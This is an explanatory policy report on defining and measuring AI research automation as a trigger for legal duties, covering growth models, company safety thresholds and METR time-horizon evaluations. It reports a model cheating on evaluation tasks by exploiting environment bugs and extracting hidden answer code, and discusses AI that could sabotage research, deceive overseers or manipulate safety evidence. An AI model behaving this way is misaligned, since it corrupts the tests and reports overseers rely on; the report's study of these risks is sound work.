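# AI research automation as a trigger for legal obligations: how to define, measure and verify it

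## What a research-automation trigger is and why anyone wants one

A research-automation trigger is a rule that changes an AI developer's legal duties once AI systems do, or speed up, a stated amount of the work of building better AI. The duties might be light, such as filing reports with a regulator, or heavy, such as giving a fixed share of computing power to safety work or waiting some months before using a new model to help build the next one. The idea became more practically important when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

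Much of the work of AI research is software engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work between two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, look for bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time.

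Automation of AI research has advanced furthest in engineering. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets from a chatbot into a text editor to using agents that write and edit whole files. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision.

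Choosing what to try next still depends more on people, though less than it used to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which a model beat the company's human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI can finish in hours or days.

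### Automation and acceleration

All of those figures concern automation, which means AI systems doing research work that people used to do. Acceleration is a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whatever the cause. Either can happen without the other, so a rule that doesn't distinguish between them may trigger obligations at the wrong time or never.

If coding takes 80% of a project's time, and deciding what to do and waiting for results take the rest, AI that makes coding instantaneous would make the project five times as fast. Further improvements in AI coding would not speed it up any more. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it is one of four patterns that Toner and colleagues use to explain why experts disagree. In another, people stay busy however much work they hand over, because further progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot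 yet make. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. In any of these cases, a company could report a very high share of automated work and see little lasting change in its rate of progress.

Progress depends on chips and staff as well as ideas, so a developer with the money to start adding either one faster than before may well improve its models faster, even if it uses no AI in its research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that the rate of progress doubled. That is an acceleration, but the rate alone does not show how much of it came from AI doing research. The part that would not have happened without AI doing research is AI-attributable acceleration, and it is by far the hardest of these quantities to observe.

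### The feedback loop

Automating AI research matters because it might accelerate itself. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the modern version, this doesn't require new chips. AI systems do research that improves software, meaning algorithms, training methods and data. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which do more research. But every field tends to use up its easy discoveries first, which works against this feedback loop.

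In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model to show how a growing AI workforce competes with the rising difficulty of research. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), progress slows because the workforce only doubles each time, and the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, then 4.5 months. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, then just over one month, and they keep getting faster until progress reaches some limit outside the model.

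In general, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software quality. Economists call the number of doublings obtained *r*, so the condition is that *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues derive this from a standard growth equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality, E is research labour, λ is the return to adding labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, which makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as software improves only if λ exceeds β, which is the same as *r* being above 1, because *r* equals λ divided by β.

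They take their values of *r* from an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three subfields of AI research, which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The data are limited, however. The 90% credible intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so a fizzle remains quite possible in two of the three subfields. Computing power also grew rapidly over the years the data cover, and some of the gains credited to better software may be due to that growth, which would make the estimates too high. Leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training tends to make them too low.

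Progress can also be fast in a fizzle. Eth and Davidson describe a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to today's yearly gains from software and hardware together. Legislators who worry about the speed of change therefore have some reason to care about heavy automation even if no explosion follows.

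### Two readings of the evidence

Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is consistent with what is known. They accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the level this would require, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI research is to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up with no growth in human labour or training compute. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort, how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. They measure capability on a scale built from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses many benchmarks into one score per model. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1. They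 set the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed about 0.15, but there is almost no direct evidence of its value. At that threshold, a model one index point better than its predecessor would make research about 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen index points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of February 2025, and Anthropic engineers surveyed in between reported getting four times as much done with AI as without it. Spread over sixteen points, that fourfold gain compounds at about 9% a point. The survey figure is very likely too high, as the paper says, and correcting it would make the estimated loop even weaker. But 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the benefit of each extra point has been growing, as the same authors believe, it is above 9% for the latest models, perhaps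 well above. Two of them, writing for METR (2026) in July about an earlier version of the paper, called the calibration "very loose" and would not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Chan and colleagues rely on Cunningham's calculation when they say that the loop is not yet strong enough. Their estimates of *r* apply to a laboratory in which AI already does everything, while the 15% test applies to laboratories as they are now. The papers do differ on the return to research, which one puts at 1.2 to 1.9 and the other at about 1, counting a wider range of inputs that includes compute. They also differ on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit research.

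More data may not settle the matter soon. Toner and colleagues report that at the Georgetown workshop, people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away the other side's evidence. If AI cannot do a task, for example, one observer may see a lasting bottleneck while another expects that AI will soon be able to do it.

### Why make the duties conditional

That stalemate is a fair part of the case for a trigger. Heavy duties imposed now would be wasted if the loop dies out, but waiting for proof could leave no time to act, because lawmaking is slow and the work happens out of sight. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives, and a trigger is one way to write that into law.

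The harm such a rule is meant to prevent arises in two ways. As AI takes over research, people understand less about how the next model was made and have fewer chances to catch its faults. And if progress speeds up, everyone has less time to respond. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capabilities may advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to understand what is happening. This is the argument for duties that shift resources to safety or slow development down, and it explains why a trigger that only produces paperwork might disappoint its supporters.

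One objection is that delay postpones benefits such as new medicines. Chan and colleagues themselves warn of another, that a badly made mechanism could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. A more basic difficulty is that there may be no clear moment to detect. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that automation is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event and will happen almost entirely out of public view. Legislators would have to set a threshold within a gradual process, using measurements that mostly belong to the companies.

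### What training compute misses

Several existing laws identify advanced models by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) rather than by research automation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before a run begins and nobody has to agree on what counts as intelligence.

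Training compute is a poor guide to research automation because it is the same whether people or AI agents designed the run. Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as software improves. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues use, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today will require 10^25 in about two years. If progress became ten times faster, the same drop would take about eleven weeks.

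Most of the relevant computing happens outside final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such runs, and the rest to experiments. When AI agents do research, the computing they use doesn't add to the training total of the model they run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

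Timing is another problem, because developers often use a new model in their own research before they release it. Duties that attach at release can therefore begin after the model has helped to build its successor. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either cover this internal use inadequately or fail to specify which indicators a company must report. Compute may still be a sensible way to decide which companies a law covers, but it cannot show when AI has taken over their research from people.

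### The six parts of a trigger

Any replacement has to settle six things. A hypothetical rule might apply when AI completes more than 40% of a developer's research work with only high-level supervision, averaged over two quarters and certified by an outside assessor. The developer would then have to give a fifth of its computing power to safety research until AI's share has stayed below 40% for a year.

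| Part | In the invented rule | What a careless draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of research work that AI completes | Whether to count lines of code, hours or finished projects |
| Threshold | 40% | Whether the line comes early enough to be of use |
| Who measures | An outside assessor | Whether the company grades itself |
| Period | Average over two quarters | Whether one unusual month can set off the duties |
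| What follows | A fifth of computing power for safety research | Whether the duty addresses the danger |
| How it ends | A year below 40% | Whether the duty can ever lapse |

The choices constrain one another. Averaging over two quarters guards against a freak result, but it also makes the rule slow to respond, and the share of work done by AI can rise quickly. Anthropic's figure rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An average over those months would have been far below 26%, so a legislator who wanted the duties in force by the time AI did 40% of the work would have to set the threshold well under 40%.

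## Choosing the event that the trigger should name

The hypothetical 40% rule takes effect when AI does a specified share of a developer's research, but legislators could choose a different trigger. It could be AI becoming able to replace a researcher of a specified grade, progress reaching a specified multiple of its past rate, or people no longer understanding or controlling the work. One of these events can happen without the others. A company could lose understanding or control of research that is moving slowly, or double its pace while people still make every important decision.

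Several AI companies have already faced this choice in their safety frameworks, voluntary documents that list dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do when its models reach them. Their thresholds for AI research are the closest thing to a draft of a legal trigger, although a court would have trouble applying much of the wording.

### How three companies define their thresholds

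Anthropic has changed its definition repeatedly. According to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it split its research threshold into two levels in March 2025. Models would reach the lower level once they could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level once they could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy and replaced both thresholds with one.

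Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, gives two ways to meet that threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons probably related to research automation. Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

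The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

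The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates acceleration from automation. The acceleration level applies when using AI in development has made progress substantially faster than it was historically. The automation level applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google is partly worried about theft and misuse. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google's concern that such models could lead to "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models", which explains why Google's response puts so much emphasis on security against theft.

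The companies' latest findings differ. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's levels as not reached. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a company goal rather than a level in its framework.

| Developer and version | Event | Baseline | Stated consequence | Latest finding |
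|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Lower: AI can fully automate entry-level research. Higher: AI can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | Lower: an entry-level researcher. Higher: the past rate of scaling | Lower: a written case on how Anthropic has reduced the risk of models pursuing unintended goals. Higher: stricter safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level in February 2026 |
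| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI can replace all research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | The cost of the staff, or the expected and fastest observed rates without significant AI help | More security and monitoring, outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and delay only in certain competitive conditions | Met, November 2026 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: AI equals a good assistant for every researcher. Critical: AI is a superhuman scientist, or progress is five times as fast | Researchers and the pace of progress in 2024 | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Research intern" announced in September 2026, outside the framework |
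| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration: AI has made progress substantially faster. Automation: AI can do the work of any AI research team | Acceleration: historical progress. Automation: the cost of a team | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use | Neither level reached by Gemini 4 Argon |

### Replacing a researcher

A threshold based on replacement describes what a model can do, so a company can in principle test for it before using the model. It also tracks a serious harm, because once AI can do a researcher's entire job, a developer can run thousands of copies and no person needs to be involved in designing the next model.

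The weakness of this event is that research can speed up a great deal before it happens. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of large acceleration before full automation. If AI does nine-tenths of every job and people do the rest, the company still needs all its staff, even though its research may be running several times faster.

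"Fully automate" is also hard to define, because a research job is not a fixed list of tasks. If researchers keep moving to the tasks AI still does badly, a company could truthfully report for years that its models cannot replace its current staff. Legislators could avoid this by asking whether AI can do the work researchers did at a fixed date, as OpenAI does with its 2024 researchers.

Defining the event by the work of junior researchers makes it come earlier but not much clearer. When Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research, it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its current policy has no entry-level test and sets the threshold at automating the entire research staff, which probably makes the finding easier to defend but much less useful as a warning.

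Cost clauses cause a subtler problem, because a change in chip prices could set off the duties. A model that does the staff's work at eight times their cost does not meet Anthropic's test, but the same model would meet it if its running cost halved, even with no new capabilities. That may be the right result, since cheap labour makes mass replacement possible.

The word "autonomous" is no easier to apply. FutureSearch estimates a 43% chance that OpenAI's announcement satisfies the milestone FutureSearch was forecasting, largely because the milestone requires an autonomous system.

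### Counting AI's share of the work

None of the three companies uses AI's share of the work as its threshold, even though Anthropic publishes a figure for it. The share tracks the loss of human involvement better than a replacement test does, because it rises gradually and reflects what the company actually lets AI do. The share also tracks exposure to attack. In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (October 2026) warn that AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later systems.

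However, the meaning of a share depends on what the total includes. Suppose that a team does 100 pieces of work a month, then has AI agents run 300 extra experiments that nobody would have run before. AI now does 75% of the work, but people do as much as they did before. Conversely, letting AI decide what the next model should be would barely change the share, because that decision is one task among thousands.

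A rule based on "AI's share" of research also needs to specify what is being measured. It could be the share of work that AI has automated, the share of computing power devoted to experiments that AI directs, or the share of model improvements that come from AI-generated ideas. Each might reach 40% in a different year. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting of any of these measures by frontier laboratories.

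### Running at a multiple of past progress

A threshold based on speed tracks the shrinking time others have to respond. Anthropic's definition is the most detailed of the three companies', but it leaves a lot unspecified.

The policy does define "double" precisely. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if a single year brings that much. An earlier version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which a reader could take to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. That would probably be a much lower threshold, since doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

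But the earlier version named its baseline years. Anthropic now compares progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. Someone therefore has to decide when AI's contributions became significant, and that decision can change the threshold a lot.

A statute triggered by a doubling in the rate of AI progress would need to fix its baseline years explicitly, as METR did when it used March 2024 to October 2025 for its own comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index rose by 8 points a year before these models and 15 points a year afterwards.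 If the baseline ended before these models, progress would count as doubled at 16 points a year, only 1 point above the later rate, whereas a baseline drawn from the later period would put the threshold at 30.

A rule also needs some test of cause. Reasoning models sped up progress when AI was doing little of the research, so a trigger based on speed alone might have fired with hardly any automation. Anthropic tries to prevent this by excluding growth in headcount, compute and general productivity. But compute is hard to separate from automation, because automated researchers run on it. If a company buys ten times as many chips to run ten times as many automated researchers, the speed-up comes from both the compute and the automation.

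Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, raises a version of this problem in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's speed-up. Ball replies that the company's programming, experiment design and data analysis run on inference compute, the computing power used to operate finished models, and that every frontier laboratory has expanded this enormously. A statute could settle the point by classifying the compute used by AI researchers as automation and the rest as compute.

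It is also unclear how much of the acceleration must come from automation. Anthropic only has to find it "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, so the standard of proof is low and the required share is unstated. Its first amended securities filing shortened the definition to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which sounds like a firmer finding than the policy requires. The vagueness mattered little this time, because METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If AI's estimated share had been 30%, Anthropic could have defended either saying that it had crossed the threshold or saying that it had not.

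The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, so a single jump in speed that then levels off would not count. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This makes sense for a threshold meant to capture the start of recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize". But it leaves a large gap for a legislator worried about oversight, because AI could be doing nearly all the research in a field where discoveries are getting harder, and the threshold would still not be met.

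Requiring a sustained change protects against a one-month spike, but the faster progress becomes, the more of it happens during the wait. At OpenAI's Critical pace, three months would bring as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 rate, and a regulator would still have to check the figures. Anthropic avoids this delay by allowing itself to act on what it expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November finding rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

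Anthropic based its filing on what it expected. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that the assessment and the filing can both be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's progress as a whole. A law that imposed duties only on individual models would not have covered the event that Anthropic reported, so a rule about speed should apply to the developer.

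### Losing understanding or control

Some of the most serious risks do not depend on speed. Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and deceive well enough to make sabotage plausible. The company expects this threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

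This threshold is defined by the conditions in which people could lose control, so it can be met before they lose it. This is sensible because the loss itself would be very hard to detect. Anthropic acknowledges that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, the company must consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. A legal duty that began only after people had lost control might rely on reports written by the systems they no longer controlled.

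An event of this kind misses research that people supervise well but that moves too fast for anyone outside the company to follow. It also misses a company that follows every internal procedure and then sells a dangerous capability before the public has any defence against it.

Ball still thinks loss of control is the only one of these dangers that warrants a prohibition. He distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers use software to write software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened.

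Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the frontier laboratories and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR's finding concerns "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that people very often specify those tasks to meet goals set by managers. He supports laws everywhere to keep people in practical control of AI development. For weak recursion, he accepts embedded evaluators, incident disclosure, strong cybersecurity, transparency and audits, but he opposes any ban on using AI to improve AI. He argues that the same capabilities could produce new medicines and materials, and that every frontier company's safety plan depends on AI to monitor other AI and help with safety research.

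### Drawing the line from outside

A legislator can use Ball's distinction only if someone can say where weak recursion ends. According to the RAND paper by Sarma and colleagues, no system that developers have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. Those two abilities could serve as markers. The paper also introduces a taxonomy of activities that bear on recursive self-improvement, which is a better starting point for a statute than a single line between ordinary tools and runaway machines.

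The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is working on the same boundary. It launched a project with an $875,000 grant because, it said, there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Krystal Jackson, who leads the work, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

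Configurations are a promising basis for a trigger because an inspector could examine them directly. Permissions and records would show whether an agent may start a large training run, change its successor's training data or approve its own results. They are much easier to check than how fast the company would have progressed without automation. The project's stated aim is to identify risk thresholds that people can act on, so it is still a research agenda and does not yet offer a number that could go into a bill.

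*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* goes further in defining thresholds for autonomous research, but states that they are not triggers for action. Legislators should be careful about borrowing them, because a threshold that helps researchers describe how far automation has gone may be too loose to determine when a company must give up a fifth of its computing power.

### Why speed still needs a rule

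The same paper's idea of "adaptation lag" is the main reply to Ball. It is close to Ord's worry about capabilities outrunning society, which can happen even if a human manager has approved every step. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the rate at which progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

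Ball accepts much of this. He thinks weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than anything seen so far, and could significantly raise the risk from the best systems. His historical examples are weakest here, because ironworking and railways took decades or centuries to spread and governments had that long to adjust.

His objection to a trigger also applies mainly to waiting periods and other limits on using new models to build their successors. A duty to spend more on safety research does not ban the use of AI in research, and a trigger could activate the embedded evaluators and audits that he favours. To justify waiting periods and similar limits, a legislator has to show that speed is dangerous even when people remain in charge.

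That is a good reason to name two events and attach different duties to them. Acceleration, measured against a fixed baseline and with a stated share due to AI, fits duties that allow more time or move resources to safety. Closer supervision should depend on what AI systems are permitted to do inside the company, whatever the rate of progress. A replacement test is most useful as an early warning, applied at a junior grade. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding measures.

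## Measuring what AI can do alone: task horizons and research benchmarks

A trigger based on replacing researchers needs a test of what AI can do without their help. The best-known measure is METR's task horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work unattended for two hours.

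### How METR computes a horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

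METR then gives the model tools and runs six attempts at each task, about a thousand attempts in all. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human takes. The curve can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

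Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, roughly the figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Then k is about 0.84, and the curve predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks and 32% of 40-hour tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of the paper that introduced the measure, reports that a fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical.

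The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate matters for a trigger. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard does not address reliability at all. However, a laboratory can get a lot of use from unreliable agents if it can easily check their results. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

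Running more attempts doesn't always help. On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An 80% standard therefore suits a rule about AI working alone better than a 50% standard does. A 99% standard would be better still, but METR would need many more tasks to measure it.

### Why the numbers are too uncertain for a statute

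To locate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The best models now fail too few tasks for METR to do this well. Time Horizon 1.1, METR's expanded suite from January 2026, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human completion times for only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this suite as nearly saturated.

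The resulting margins of error are very wide. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, does not take the 12 hours literally, partly because METR had to guess the human times for many of the longest tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, a developer could argue that a model with this confidence interval was at 6 hours while a regulator argued that it was at 60, and the data would not rule out either.

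Legislators could specify which end of the interval counts, but the trigger would fire very late if they chose the lower end and early if they chose the upper end. With the upper end, it would also fire sooner the fewer long tasks a suite had, because less evidence makes the interval wider.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% horizon changed enormously depending on how METR treated these attempts:

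| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Each treatment has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three values robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Experts can reasonably reach a judgement this way, but a statute that set its threshold in hours would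 have had no usable figure.

Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models were the same. If a law names a fixed version of the task suite, models will eventually become too capable for it to measure. Letting the evaluator update the suite avoids this, but it also lets the evaluator move the legal threshold by choosing different tasks. A workable statute would need a procedure for testing older models on the new tasks and restating the threshold to match.

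METR published a newer set of evaluations on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new evaluations add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks should help METR measure stronger models, but perhaps not for long. If horizons double every four months, a suite that can measure horizons four times as long stays useful for only eight months longer.

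OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity does not depend on a set of tasks that models can outgrow, and OpenAI wants developers to compare it after each model's initial training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that it does not capture anything a model learns in later training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, even though METR estimates their horizons at about four minutes and about six hours, so a trigger based on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that change.

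### A 40-hour threshold, worked through

Suppose a trigger is set at an 80% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, and the best model in May 2026 had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. To reach the trigger, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 12.9 (40 ÷ 3.1), or 3.7 doublings.

How long that takes depends on which period's trend one extrapolates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the later version of METR's original paper, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the trigger would be met after 26 months, in July 2028. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, at which rate the trigger would be met after 15 months, in August 2027.

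The starting value matters less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the May figure at 4 hours. With that figure, the trigger would fire about six weeks earlier at the faster rate.

The faster rate fits recent models better, but it may not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a sizeable share of computing power.

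Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after seeing METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too conservative. A legislator who plans for July 2028 could be eleven months late, so the faster rate is safer to plan around.

### Tests closer to research

Most METR tasks are ordinary technical work. Some other tests resemble AI research more closely, and they give very different impressions of progress.

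Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small AI model. They made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A speed-up is easy to measure, and the test can stay useful as models improve because it has no pass mark. But it covers one narrow job with a clear goal, and under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a project can save at most the time that part took. If running such code takes a fifth of a project's time, a 3-times speed-up shortens the project by 13% and a 52-times speed-up by just under 20%. The benefit is larger if the laboratory uses the saved time to run more experiments.

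Agents do worse when they must also decide what counts as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering in both cases, but the original researchers rejected the results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that engineering was no longer the main obstacle.

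METR's November evaluations had similar results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are more relevant to automated research than a coding score, but harder to use in law, because another panel of experts might set the bar elsewhere. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

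OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on real research work. In the November 2026 update to *Research acceleration*, the company estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

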